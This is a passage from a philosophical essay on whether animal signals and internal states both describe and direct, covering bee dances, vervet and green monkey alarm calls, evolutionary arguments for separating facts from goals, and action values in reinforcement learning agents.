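A note in Millikan's own text may contain the strongest evidence against treating the bee dance as a simple trigger. Drawing on the psychologist Randy Gallistel's work, she reports that a bee will not respond to a dance for nectar at a place where it has previously found a large body of water. If so, the bee checks the dance against what it knows about the landscape before it acts. It seems to combine two descriptions, "nectar there" and "water there", and reject one of them.

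The finding goes back to experiments by the biologist James Gould in the 1980s. He trained foragers to visit a feeder on a boat in a lake, and few of the bees that followed their dances turned up at it. But arrivals are only indirect evidence of what the followers decided. A bee that set out and failed to find the feeder would look the same as one that never left, and a lake may not provide the smells and sights near the food that bees partly rely on for the last part of the search. In 2008, Margaret Wray and colleagues reported a new version of the experiment in which bees did not reject dances for a site on a lake. Gould's result is therefore poor support for the claim that bees judge whether a dance is plausible.

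Bees do ignore the location in a dance for a more ordinary reason, their memory of other places. Christoph Grüter and colleagues, also in 2008, studied experienced foragers that followed a dancer carrying a flower scent they knew from somewhere else. In 93% of cases the followers relied on their own memory instead of the dance, even when they had followed it closely. For these bees, the dance worked as a reminder that a familiar kind of flower was worth visiting again. The dance's function could still be to send bees to the place it indicates, but following a dance isn't enough to make a bee go there.

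A 2011 study by Randolf Menzel and colleagues casts doubt on Millikan's assumption that a mark on the bee's inner map has only one use. They used radar to track bees that knew one feeding site and had followed a dance for another. Some bees flew to one of the sites and then straight across to the other, a route that neither their training nor the dance had given them. It seems that bees can combine a location from a dance with their own memories to find a new route. Such a mark still serves foraging, so it isn't a pure description with no particular purpose, but it has more than one use within foraging. This makes the bee a less convincing example of an undivided state than the dance alone suggests.

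### Functional reference

Biologists often describe vervet alarms and chicken food calls as "functionally referential". Peter Marler and colleagues introduced the term in 1992 for calls that work somewhat like words but are not produced the way people produce words. Callers must give such a call only, or nearly only, in response to a particular kind of thing, such as eagles, and listeners must respond to it appropriately when they have no other evidence that the thing is there.

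These criteria concern only when callers call and what listeners do. A caller could meet the first without thinking of an eagle, being frightened, or intending to warn anyone, and a listener could meet the second by running for cover without forming a belief that there is an eagle. The hen's call in Lewis's simplest game would meet both criteria. So showing that a call is functionally referential isn't enough to determine whether it describes, directs or does both.

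Recent fieldwork has the same limitation. *Evidence for Semantic Communication in Alarm Calls of Wild Sichuan Snub-Nosed Monkeys* (2025) reports that wild males responded to recordings of their species' alarm calls with appropriate defences against predators, and concludes that the calls are functionally referential. This adds a species to the list, but the monkeys would respond the same way if the calls only triggered defences.

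Vervet alarm calls, the textbook case, meet the requirement on callers less well than they first appeared to. Price and colleagues analysed the original recordings and could assign 98.7% of 235 female calls to the right predator from their sound alone. When they included similar calls from fights, accuracy across all contexts fell to 71.4%, mainly because calls to eagles resembled calls given during aggression. Only the females' chirps at leopards clearly met the requirement. Snowdon, reviewing the field forty years after the vervet experiments, found clear evidence of predator-specific alarms in only a few other species.

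How specific a call seems also depends on which situations researchers compare and how finely they divide them. Measures of information in signalling games have the same problem. One response is to stop requiring calls to be specific, and to say that listeners rely more on context when a call is less specific. Fischer goes further in *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now* (2020), arguing that monkey calls mean things only in the way that smoke means fire, because listeners have learned what tends to go with them. In 2012, she and Brandon Wheeler had argued that the concept of functional reference had become a "red herring" in the search for the origins of language.

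An experiment with a drone supports Fischer's view of listeners. Green monkeys in Senegal had ignored a model eagle, so Franziska Wegdell, Kurt Hammerschmidt and Fischer tested their response to a new threat from the air. They flew a drone over 80 of the monkeys, according to Scientific American's *Monkey Cousins Use Similar Calls*. The monkeys gave alarm calls and some ran for cover. The calls differed from those they gave to leopards and snakes, and closely resembled the eagle alarms of East African vervets, although the two lineages separated an estimated two to three and a half million years ago.

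A few days later, the team hid a loudspeaker near a monkey foraging away from the others and played the sound of the drone. *Green monkey responses to drones*, the team's own account, reports that the monkey looked up and scanned the sky. From this and further playbacks, the researchers concluded that a single exposure can be enough for a monkey to learn what a sound indicates. The sample was small, with 14 monkeys according to Smithsonian Magazine.

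The recording was of the drone's motors, so on Millikan's theory the sound isn't a representation, because nothing had the function of producing it to inform or direct the monkeys. Yet they responded to it much as vervets respond to an eagle alarm. Looking up in response to a sound is therefore weak evidence that the sound has content. The response does show that listeners can connect a sound with a kind of threat very quickly, without generations of selection for a particular response to that sound.

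### What playback leaves out

Playback experiments use recorded calls, so they can only reveal what listeners do, not the caller's state of mind. They can show that listeners respond to a call without seeing its cause, that their response depends on what they already know, or that they group calls by something other than sound. Price and colleagues describe field experiments in which vervets that had stopped responding to one call from fights between groups also responded less to another that sounded different. The monkeys seem to have treated the two as equivalent, but this might be because both calls indicated the same thing or because both directed listeners to respond in the same way.

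To find out about the caller, researchers have to study calling. Infant vervets give eagle alarms to pigeons and even falling leaves, and become more selective as they grow up. They can't be copying adults when they call at leaves, because adults don't do that. The calls seem largely innate, as the green monkeys' response to the drone also suggests. So experience refines what sets off a call much more than it changes the call.

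None of this requires a caller to represent an eagle. Price and colleagues suggest that different representations may produce similar motivational states, and therefore similar calls. That would explain why vervets give the same kind of call to snakes and to rival groups, since both might combine aversion with aggression. They cite an experiment in which squirrel monkeys could seek or avoid electrical stimulation of parts of their brains, and gave different calls depending on which they did. But male chickens are more likely to give food calls when a hen is present, so finding food doesn't automatically trigger the call. An animal could still respond to an audience without intending to inform it.

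Millikan's account of the call doesn't depend on what the caller has in mind. A vervet with separate beliefs and desires could give a pushmi-pullyu call to a vervet whose inner states were all pushmi-pullyu. An animal's signals are only partial evidence of whether it keeps facts and goals separate in its own mind.

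## Why evolution would separate facts from goals

Undivided states are fast and need few resources, and many animals seem to get by with them, so it isn't obvious why any animal would evolve separate states for facts and goals. A state that only describes takes resources to form and keep, and it doesn't help the animal unless other machinery uses it.

Most explanations start from Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis, which he set out in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996). The thesis is that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with complexity in its environment. Complexity here means variety that matters to the organism. If an animal does well by always approaching light, its environment is simple in this respect. Candles made the moth's environment more complex, because some lights became harmful to approach. The thesis doesn't imply that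 more cognition is always better, because the machinery it requires may burden the organism more than the better behaviour helps it.

### When one cue is not enough

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Sterelny applied the thesis to beliefs. According to Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015), Sterelny starts with detection systems, which link one cue to one response. A cockroach, for example, runs when hair cells on its head detect a gust of air. Enough gusts come from striking toads to make running worthwhile. Spurrett treats detection systems as pushmi-pullyu states.

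Detection systems work well in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where simple cues reliably indicate what matters. They work less well if the same cue can have several causes, and worse if other organisms produce the cue to mislead. Some predators copy the flashes fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that approach.

One remedy is to combine several cues, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. To tell their own eggs from those that cuckoos lay in their nests, reed warblers take into account an egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. But robust tracking doesn't by itself separate facts from goals. If a warbler's assessment of an egg only serves to make the bird reject or keep it, the assessment still describes and directs at once, like the cockroach's response to a gust, although it uses more information.

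The other remedy is response breadth, where one detected fact can lead to several actions. An animal that notices a predator might flee, approach it, or carry on while watching more carefully, depending partly on its own condition. Sterelny thinks that robust tracking and response breadth together produce decoupled states, which track features of the world but "do not have the function of controlling particular behaviors". Response breadth seems to account for most of the separation between facts and goals, because when a fact can lead to several actions, something other than the fact has to determine which one the animal performs.

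Papineau holds that a state loses its directive content at this point, and he describes beliefs as having "no effects to call their own". In *Human Minds*, he argues that a mind made up of specialised modules would need a further system to combine their information when selecting behaviour, and that this system would amount to an extra module for reasoning about means and ends. He suggests that some power of this kind may separate humans from other animals. If so, many animals could have states that guide several behaviours but lack what they would need to use them as freely as people use beliefs.

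### Degrees of separation

The pressures Sterelny describes can act gradually, and may produce states in which facts and goals are only partly separated. Danón (2016), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees*, uses Millikan's work to distinguish several grades of separation. She is mainly interested in what chimpanzees might attribute to one another, but the same grades apply to an animal's own states.

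A pure pushmi-pullyu state triggers its response automatically. In the slightly older rat pup, the signal leads to sucking only when the pup is hungry. Danón calls this a "pushmi-possible-pullyu" state, a name taken from an earlier writer. A "pushmi-multiple-pullyu" state allows different responses to one object. For example, a chimpanzee may see a leaf as something to soak up water with, wipe itself with or sit on, depending on its needs and circumstances.

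Even these flexible states may consist of fixed pairs of descriptions and actions, so that the animal can't detach a description and join it to a new goal. In Danón's example, a chimpanzee can represent a leaf as usable as a hat and a stone as usable as a hammer, but can't recombine the parts to represent the leaf as usable as a hammer.

Memory doesn't guarantee separation either. To explain experiments in which infants seem to expect people to act on false beliefs, Danón introduces an undivided state that a person formed earlier and still has. For example, someone who saw a toy go into a dark box may keep a state that represents the toy as being there and directs them to fetch it when motivated, even after the toy has moved. Similarly, the well-fed chick that goes to the food an hour after its mother's call might have stored "food there, and go when hungry" as one state, so the delay alone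 wouldn't show that it had separated the food's location from the direction to go there.

On this account, separating facts from goals lets an animal recombine what it detects with what it wants more freely. In every situation it was prepared for, an animal with enough fixed pairings of the two could act just as one that separates them would. Their behavior would differ when an old fact became relevant to a new need, or when an old need could be met in a new way.

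### Counting the links

A second argument for the split is that a large collection of fixed pairs takes up space. Suppose an animal can be in 10 kinds of situation and has 6 needs, such as food, water and sleep. If it relies on direct links, it may need one for each pairing, so that being near a stream leads to one response when it is thirsty and another when it is hungry. That makes up to 10 × 6 = 60 links. If the animal instead has one store for facts, another for goals, and a process that draws on both, it needs only 10 + 6 = 16 connections to that process. An eleventh kind of situation would require up to six more direct links, but only one more connection to the process.

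Linking each of *n* situations directly to each of *m* needs takes *nm* connections, while separate stores for facts and goals take *n* + *m*. Separate stores therefore take fewer connections when *nm* > *n* + *m*. With 20 situations and 12 needs, they take 32 connections instead of 240. With two situations and two needs, both arrangements take four. With a single need, separate stores take one more connection than direct links, however many situations there are.

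This count leaves out the information the combining process has to store. If that process needed a separate instruction for each pairing, it would still contain 60 links. There is a saving only if one rule covers many pairings.

Navigation is a good example of such a rule. Suppose the 10 situations are places, and the animal can satisfy each need at one of them. With direct links, it needs a response for every need at every place. With a map, it needs the positions of the 10 places and the place where it can satisfy each of the 6 needs, which makes 16 entries. It can work out which way to go from any place by comparing two positions. If the spring dries up and the animal finds another, it has to change one entry, while an animal with direct links might have to change ten. The bees that flew straight from one feeding site to another may have been using a map like this.

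The map has disadvantages too. Working out a route takes time, which a cockroach in front of a toad doesn't have. It also takes memory and attention that the animal could use for something else. A wrong entry can also do more damage than a wrong link, because it can spoil every journey that relies on it rather than just one kind of response.

Many pairings may also never matter, since the animal may sleep in only two of the places and never be thirsty in some of the others. If fewer than 16 of the 60 pairings ever come up, direct links are the smaller arrangement even before we count the extra work of inference. So the argument depends on how many combinations an animal actually faces, which is fewer than the number we get by multiplying.

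### Whether representation is more efficient

The philosopher Armin Schulz argues that representation can benefit an animal by helping it do the same things more efficiently, even if it doesn't enable the animal to do anything new. *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* summarises this argument from his 2018 book *Efficient Cognition* and uses an ape deciding whether to join a coalition as an example.

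Suppose, to put invented numbers on his example, that there are five ways an attractive coalition can look and four ways to make an offer, such as a gesture or an eye movement. An ape that relied on reflexes would need up to 20 links, one from each combination of look and offer to joining. If it first grouped what it saw into "attractive coalition" and "offer", it would need nine links to these two states and one rule to join when both occurred.

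Neither grouping nor the warbler's use of several cues separates facts from goals. The ape could have a state for "attractive offer" whose only use was to make it join. So Schulz gives a separate argument for representing goals. A goal lets an animal compute its response instead of looking it up in a table, as the animal with the map does when it compares two positions. According to *The Evolution of Conative Representational Decision Making*, a chapter of his book, this benefit comes from patterns in how the organism reacts to the world, not from patterns in the world's states. Without patterns in its reactions, the animal has nothing to compute and might as well keep the table.

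Schulz concludes that representation benefits an animal when the right response depends on many perceptual states, the environment changes fairly often, and the animal can compute the response without much difficulty. Ape coalitions are a plausible case because they change often and an ape can take its time judging them from a few variables, such as size and rank.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Schulz's *Efficient Cognition* questions whether these costs are comparable. In one of Schulz's examples, representation reduces the behavioural dispositions an organism must "store and consider" from 16 to eight. But an organism that runs on reflexes doesn't consider its dispositions, and doesn't store them the way other animals store information. Growing and maintaining its connections uses energy, whereas inference also uses time and attention.

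Even with a common unit, the result might depend on how we define efficiency. Suppose one system achieves 10 units of benefit for 2 units of effort, and another achieves 20 for 8. The second is more efficient if we subtract effort from benefit (12 against 8), but the first is more efficient if we divide benefit by effort (5 against 2.5). According to the review, psychologists have both kinds of measure, and Schulz chooses neither. The objection also applies to the count of 60 links against 16, since a link and a step of inference don't use the same kind of resource.

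### Why an animal would represent what it wants

These arguments explain states that describe better than they explain states that direct. Sterelny thinks we should expect this. The parts of an animal's body mostly benefit from its survival, so selection should make the signals between them clearer over time, not misleading. If thirst reliably indicates a lack of water, a fixed ranking of drives could tell an animal's needs apart well enough, and represented goals would add little. He allows that humans, and perhaps some other species, have evolved represented goals, because such goals can be learned, ranked, and fitted to needs that are new to the species.

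Spurrett answers that signals inside the body can be unclear even if nothing is trying to deceive anyone. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Salt receptors respond differently depending on how much sodium is already in the body. To tell whether it is cold, an animal has to combine signals from receptors that are unevenly spread over its skin. On the human face, cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the nose, while the lips have almost none.

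He also argues that perfectly clear signals wouldn't be enough. A cold animal could shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and the feeling of cold isn't enough to determine which is best. The energy, time and danger involved in each option also vary from one occasion to the next. A fixed ranking of needs handles such choices badly. Suppose thirst always takes priority over hunger, and an animal can go to a pool with 10 units of water and no food or one with 9 units of water and plenty of food. It will go to the first pool, because no amount of food can make up for one unit of water.

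Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, proposes that animals evolved preferences to deal with this problem. He defines preferences as states that represent how much an animal can expect to gain from the actions open to it, given its situation and condition. To compare a drink with a meal or a safer route, an animal needs to value them on one scale. Spurrett expects preferences to evolve when the same body parts have several uses, simple cues are unreliable guides to action, the benefits of having preferences outweigh the drawbacks, and natural selection has some way of producing them.

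He finds support in experiments on eye movements. Monkeys learned to choose between targets by looking at them, and were rewarded with juice. Before they looked, the activity of the neurons for each movement varied with its expected reward. Later work found that such neurons also responded to the value of social rewards, which is some evidence of a common scale for comparing different rewards.

It is less clear that this explains the split. Spurrett says that preferences in his sense needn't represent goals and can be built into the circuits that produce movement. The monkeys' neurons seem both to register what a movement is worth and to help produce it, which makes them look more like pushmi-pullyu states than like a desire that could combine with any fact. An animal could rank its actions very well without a separate state for what the actions were meant to achieve.

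So selection for better choices is not the same as selection for goals. The case for goals seems to rest on the kind of saving the map illustrates, where an animal can use the same goal from many starting points and work out an action it has never linked with that goal.

### From "it would pay" to "it happened"

Natural selection doesn't produce everything that would be useful. The review of Schulz's book points out that representational decision-making could only be an adaptation if it was heritable and gave an advantage to the organisms that had it, and that Schulz doesn't discuss heritability. A general ability is also harder to investigate than a specific one, such as recognising faces, because no particular behaviour shows what it is for.

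Each step toward the split also has to benefit the animal. Danón's grades suggest how this could happen, since an animal benefits from adding a condition to a reflex, and then from adding further responses, even if it never acquires a fact it can use freely. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett notes that beliefs and preferences needn't have evolved together, just as a way of storing food in tins was patented more than forty years before a general-purpose tin opener. He finds it implausible that belief-like states came first, because they would have had no way to influence what the animal did. But preferences could have been useful to an animal that only responded to what was in front of it. Sea slugs, for example, are capable of some learning from reward, and researchers have not found that they use stored descriptions of their surroundings.

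Spurrett also considers whether the two halves developed together out of pushmi-pullyu states. An animal with many such states would sometimes have one directing its limbs to approach something while another directed them to scratch an itch. It would need a way to choose between them, and a separate system of preferences would be an efficient one. Spurrett argues that preferences could have come first, but doesn't claim that they did. His main evidence is that artificial agents can learn to choose well without a world model.

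Simulated evolution could provide a stronger test. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) measured how much the internal states of simulated agents represented about their environment beyond what their sensors supplied at the time, and found that this capacity emerged over thousands of generations. This supports the claim that selection can favour states that keep track of the world. It doesn't show whether those states were decoupled from particular actions, because a state can carry information about the past and still guide only one movement.

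A simulation to test the wiring argument would have to vary the number of needs, how often the environment changed, and the penalties for links and delays. Researchers could then check whether networks developed reusable states for facts and goals under the conditions that should favour them. If such states appeared just as often with one need as with six, that would be evidence against the wiring argument.

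Comparing living species might also test these accounts, but it would not easily decide between them, because Schulz acknowledges that his theory favours much the same environments as Sterelny's and Millikan's, though for a different reason. Comparison is also harder if evolution did not proceed in clear steps. In *Towers and Trees*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) observes that evolution branches instead of climbing a ladder and that gradual change may be more likely than separate stages, though he asks whether some important inventions might still fall into a natural order. Experiments that change how much an animal wants a particular outcome test more directly whether it represents that outcome separately.

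These accounts give reasons why separate states would be useful, but they explain much less about how a state that both describes and directs would turn into two. Artiga's objection that the split is unexplained therefore still has some force.

### Where undivided states should persist

By the same arguments, many states should never split. This is clearest for a body part with only one use, because there are no other actions to weigh up. Spurrett compares such cases to a car's airbag, which a sensor can set off without input from any other system. Undivided states should also persist where one cue is reliable, where delay is dangerous, or where the right response stays the same for generations. Spurrett suggests that a newborn's first efforts to feed may be so important that it makes sense for them to happen without any comparison with alternatives.

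A simple mechanism can sometimes replace a fact and a goal. Sea slugs eat almost any animal matter, including eggs, but while laying their own eggs they release a hormone that stops their mouths from moving, so they don't need to recognise the eggs as theirs or want to protect them. The shape of the body can be enough, too. The placement of a female cricket's ears helps her find a singing male, according to work that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews cites against the assumption that flexible behaviour always requires representation.

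These conditions can hold for one activity but not another in the same animal. Spurrett imagines an omnivore that has detailed preferences about food but switches between foraging and other activities by a much cruder method. We should therefore expect an animal to have some states that are undivided, some that have conditions or several responses attached, and a few that are available for many purposes. Sterelny thinks that even in humans the change to acting on represented goals is very unlikely to be complete.

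## Action values in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning methods give artificial agents states called action values, which closely resemble Spurrett's preferences. An agent that stores nothing else can still choose well by taking the action with the highest value. Action values therefore seem to describe and direct at once, and they are easier to study than a hen's call because we know the rules that produce and use them.

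### What an action value records

In reinforcement learning, the environment is a set of states, such as positions in a maze. Each action brings the agent a reward, which is often zero, and takes it to a new state. The return is the sum of all the rewards from some point onwards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less. A reward one step later counts γ times its size, and a reward two steps later counts γ² times its size. The value of action *a* in state *s* is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy π:

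*Q*<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

In Q-learning, the agent starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after each step. If it takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′, it makes this change:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The maximum is the highest value among the actions available in the new state. The reward just received plus the discounted maximum gives a new estimate of the return. The square brackets contain the prediction error, which is the new estimate minus the old one. The learning rate α is the fraction of this error that the agent corrects.

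Suppose an agent starts each trip at a junction in a maze. Turning left leads to a room with cheese worth 10, and turning right leads to a room with water worth 6. The turns earn no reward. If the discount is 0.9, the value of turning left is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the value of turning right is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the agent turns left.

The 9 is a prediction, and it is wrong if turning left doesn't lead to a return of 9. It is also the reason the agent turns left. But it doesn't record that there is cheese on the left. The agent would store the same number if the room contained nuts worth 10 instead, or if the left turn led through an extra room to a meal worth about 11.1. The number also doesn't record why the outcome is good, such as that the agent is hungry.

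### When the cheese becomes worthless

Now suppose the cheese becomes worthless and the agent corrects half of each error. The agent discovers the cheese's new value only by making the trip.

| Trip | Value of turning left at the junction | Value after the turn | Value of eating after the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 4.5 | 1.25 |

The value of turning left doesn't change on the first trip, because the agent updates it on entering the cheese room, when it still expects eating to be worth 10. On the second trip it expects 5, so the new estimate for turning left is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the value moves halfway from 9 to that estimate, reaching 6.75. After the third trip the value is 4.5, below the 5.4 for turning right, so the agent turns right on the fourth trip.

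This agent is model-free, meaning it chooses by stored values or a stored policy. A model-based agent stores where each action leads and, separately, how much reward it gets there, and calculates the values when it has to choose. If it also corrected half of each error, one disappointing meal would lower its estimate of the cheese's reward from 10 to 5. It would then calculate that turning left was worth 4.5 and turn right on the second trip.

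A different experiment shows that the two agents differ in more than speed. Suppose that, before any further trips, someone puts each agent straight into the cheese room until it has learned that the cheese is worth nothing. Back at the junction, the model-based agent turns right, but the model-free agent turns left because nothing connects what it learned in the room to the 9 it stored at the junction. A higher learning rate would not prevent this mistake, since the agent can only correct the 9 after making the turn. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes the difference on such tests as categorical.

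An agent with stored values can avoid the mistake if it also replays its experience. Between trips, it could recall that turning left led to the cheese room and apply the Q-learning update to this memory. One replay would lower the value of turning left from 9 to 4.5, and the agent would turn right without a wasted trip. Its choice would still depend on one number per action, but the agent would also hold a record of where each action leads.

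### Predicting places apart from rewards

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is between these two designs. For each state, the agent stores how much time it expects to spend in every other state, with later visits discounted. It also stores how rewarding each state is. To get a value, it multiplies the expected visits by the rewards and adds up the results:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) *w*(*s*′)

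Here *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the expected discounted time in state *s*′ for an agent starting in *s*, and *w*(*s*′) is the reward there. The agent can store the same predictions for each action. At the junction, it predicts 0.9 discounted visits to the cheese room and none to the water room if it turns left, so the value of turning left is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If someone puts the agent in the cheese room and it learns that the reward there is now zero, the value of turning left becomes 0.9 × 0 = 0. The agent then turns right on its next trip, as the model-based agent does.

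Suppose that the cheese is worth 10 again but the agent has to go through a hall to reach it. The agent predicts 0.9 visits to the hall and 0.81 to the cheese room if it turns left, so the value of turning left is 8.1. Someone then blocks the passage from the hall to the cheese and puts the agent in the hall until it has learned that it can't get through. This changes the agent's predictions from the hall but not its predictions for turning left at the junction, so it still calculates a value of 8.1 and walks towards the blocked passage. A model-based agent would combine the facts that left leads to the hall and that the hall no longer leads to the cheese, and turn right.

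Russek and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of larger mazes. After an agent with a successor representation had explored a maze at random, they repeatedly placed it at a spot that now contained a reward. When they put it back at the start, it took the shortest path to the reward. It failed when they placed a barrier on a path it had learned and let it discover the barrier only from the adjacent square. No parameter settings made it pass this test. Agents that recomputed the predicted visits when they had to choose did better in principle, but they needed a model of single steps.

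The successor representation only partly separates facts from goals. Its predicted visits can stay the same while rewards change, but they are the visits the agent expects if it keeps following its current policy. Once the cheese is worthless and the agent has started turning right, it will come to predict more visits to the water room from the junction, though the maze hasn't changed. So these predictions describe both the maze and the agent's habits, and a change in the agent's goals will eventually make them out of date. They resemble the expectations that Millikan thinks come with intentions, which also depend on what the person is going to do.

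### Agents that store only a policy

Some agents don't consult values when they act. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. An agent trained this way might store a number for each action, which researchers call a preference. Unlike Spurrett's preferences, these numbers don't estimate gain. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to *e* raised to its preference. With preferences of 2 for left and 0 for right, it turns left about 88% of the time.

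Adding 1,000 to both preferences doesn't change these probabilities. Adding 1,000 to both action values also wouldn't change the choices of an agent that always takes the highest-valued action, but its values would then predict a return of 1,009 from turning left, which is badly wrong. Preferences can lead to poor results, but they have no accuracy condition because there is no quantity they are supposed to match.

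Papineau's recipe could still give the preferences descriptive content. Training strengthened left turns because they led to more reward, so on his recipe the difference between the two preferences represents that left is the better turn. By the same reasoning, a beaver's splash represents danger. Policy preferences are therefore much like the simple signals in Artiga's dispute with Millikan, while the case for counting an action value as a description is clearer.

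In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue that even policy-gradient agents need value to learn. In the basic method, the agent tries some actions, adds up the rewards that follow, and makes the actions it took more likely in proportion to this return. It can't use only the immediate reward, because both turns in the maze earn zero immediately, so neither would ever become more likely. The return from one trip is a rough estimate of the action's value, which the agent uses once and discards.

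This kind of agent is even slower to abandon worthless cheese. A trip to the left now has a return of zero, so in the basic method it doesn't change the preferences. The agent learns only from the roughly 12% of trips on which it turns right. With a step size of 0.1, one such trip, with its return of 5.4, reduces the probability of turning left from 88% to about 74%. Many versions avoid this problem by comparing each return with the average, so that a return of zero counts against the action.

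Fox and Loewenstein add that value-based agents have a policy too, since they derive one from their values whenever they act. They think a model of behaviour should include the entire algorithm, not just the numbers it keeps between trips. On this view, a policy-gradient agent has descriptive states while it is learning. If someone stops the learning and keeps only the policy, the returns disappear, and any remaining descriptive content must be in the states that produce the actions.

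Some evidence suggests that animals may learn policies directly. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* reports that a policy-learning model fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a matched value-learning model. Many artificial agents learn a policy and a value estimate together, often in one network.

### Beliefs, desires or both

An action value resembles both a belief and a desire. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) say that belief-like states track what is probable and desire-like states track what is valuable to the agent. They also distinguish the two by direction of fit. An action value tracks what is valuable, as a desire does, but it changes to fit the world, as a belief does. When the agent expects a return of 9 and gets less, it lowers the value.

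Cushman (2013), who applies reinforcement learning to moral psychology, describes the model-free system as assigning value to actions "intrinsically based on past experience". The other system derives values from a causal model of the world. Cushman's description of the model-free system makes the stored value look more like a liking for the action than a belief about its results. The agent in the maze keeps turning left after learning, in the cheese room, that the cheese is worthless, much as someone might go on liking a walk to a café that has closed. But the agent would stop after enough disappointing trips, which shows that the value still depends on results.

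Two online essays interpret learned values in opposite ways. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* imagines an agent whose desires are edited by a simple-minded demon. If the agent has ten points of desire for something but gets a reward of minus five from it, the demon adjusts the agent's desires to reduce the discrepancy. On this view, reward changes what the agent wants but doesn't show that it believed something false. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought* proposes that brains treat their values as something to learn about "in the usual epistemic way". A commenter objected that learning about something implies there is a fact for beliefs to converge on, and doubted that human desires converge on anything.

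The objection seems weaker for action values, because there is a fact about the return that they can converge on. There may be no further fact about whether the reward was worth having, but an action value can still estimate the return accurately, and in that sense count as a belief.

How the agent uses its values also affects what they represent. To choose well at the junction, it only needs to rank the turns correctly. If it wrongly stored 7 for turning left, it would still turn left. By Papineau's recipe, values used just for this choice would represent only which turn is better, as the preferences of a policy-gradient agent do.

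But Q-learning also uses the size of the values. If a corridor leads to the junction, the agent learns that entering the corridor is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the value were wrongly 7, it would learn 6.3, and might choose a different route worth 7.5. This is a reason to say that the 9 represents a return of 9, and not merely that left is better.

This second use also means that an action value isn't tied to one behaviour, since the agent can use it to assess a corridor without turning left. But the value is only used to assess actions, whereas the belief about the umbrella can help someone infer that Susan has returned it.

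The directive side is less clear, since the value of 9 alone doesn't direct the agent to turn left. If turning right were worth 12, the agent would still store 9 for turning left but would turn right. The comparison between the two values directs the agent, so the best candidate for a pushmi-pullyu state is the whole set of values at the junction. Even this may not satisfy Ward, who requires a command to be able to produce the same outcome through different behaviours, because the values favour one turn whatever it leads to.

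A model-based agent is closer to a split system, but its two stores aren't simply beliefs and desires. Its record of where each turn leads is a good example of a descriptive state, because the agent can use it for any goal. Its record that cheese is worth 10 makes it seek cheese, but that record is also an estimate, which the agent corrects if the cheese turns out to be worth less. So the state that sets the goal may both describe and direct, even in an agent that stores it separately from its knowledge of the maze.

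### Categories drawn by a goal

All these agents take for granted a division of the world into states, such as the cheese room and the water room. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* argues that some of an agent's values lie in how it divides up possibilities, so a complete account of its values cannot be independent of its descriptions. For example, an agent that treated both rooms as "a room with something to eat or drink" could not come to prefer one to the other.

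Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) build this idea into a formal theory in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. They were inspired by Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group things together because they serve the same purpose. For example, different objects count as cups to a thirsty person because she could drink from any of them. The theory similarly derives an agent's states from its goal.

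An experience here is a sequence of observations and actions. A goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, and a "telic state" is a set of distributions that the goal ranks equally. Suppose someone wants to walk to the park and has six routes to choose from. If she only cares about getting there, all six belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, her goal divides them into two telic states, one for the routes that pass her café and one for those that don't.

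The agent learns by changing its policy so that its experiences become statistically closer to those in a desirable telic state. Amir and colleagues apply this to an agent that chooses between two levers and has the goal of winning a certain number of times. The agent learns to divide its choices between the levers in a way that resembles probability matching, as people often do in such tasks. They also expect brain areas that seem to encode only states or only values to encode both, though they call their neural predictions speculative.

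A telic state joins describing and valuing by definition, but the theory constructs it from a separate model and goal. The agent uses a model of its environment, which the theory assumes is fixed, to estimate which experiences a policy would produce. The goal then ranks those experiences. If the woman gives up coffee, she can keep her knowledge of the streets and regroup the routes. So the agent seems to have a split system underneath its telic states.

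She also couldn't rely on telic states alone, because sorting experiences this way discards whatever doesn't matter to the current goal, as Amir and colleagues acknowledge. If she remembered only which routes reached the park, then when she later wanted coffee, she wouldn't know which ones passed the café. She would need a fuller memory or a map.

The theory connects description and direction more closely when an agent selects its own goals. In an earlier paper, *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024), Amir and colleagues also define states by goals. A set of these telic states is controllable if the agent can reach each of them through a series of limited changes to its policy. If one is too far away, their algorithm adds an intermediate state and revises the goal to rank it between the others, so the agent's categories and its goal change together. In the opening of a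 chess game, for example, a player does better to aim at controlling the centre than at checkmate.

A goal isn't worth having just because it is controllable. An agent indifferent to everything would have only one telic state and would already be in it. Amir and colleagues therefore balance the effort of reaching telic states against how finely those states divide experience. Something must still determine how much detail is worth the effort, and they don't derive that from the states themselves.

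### Predictions that make themselves true

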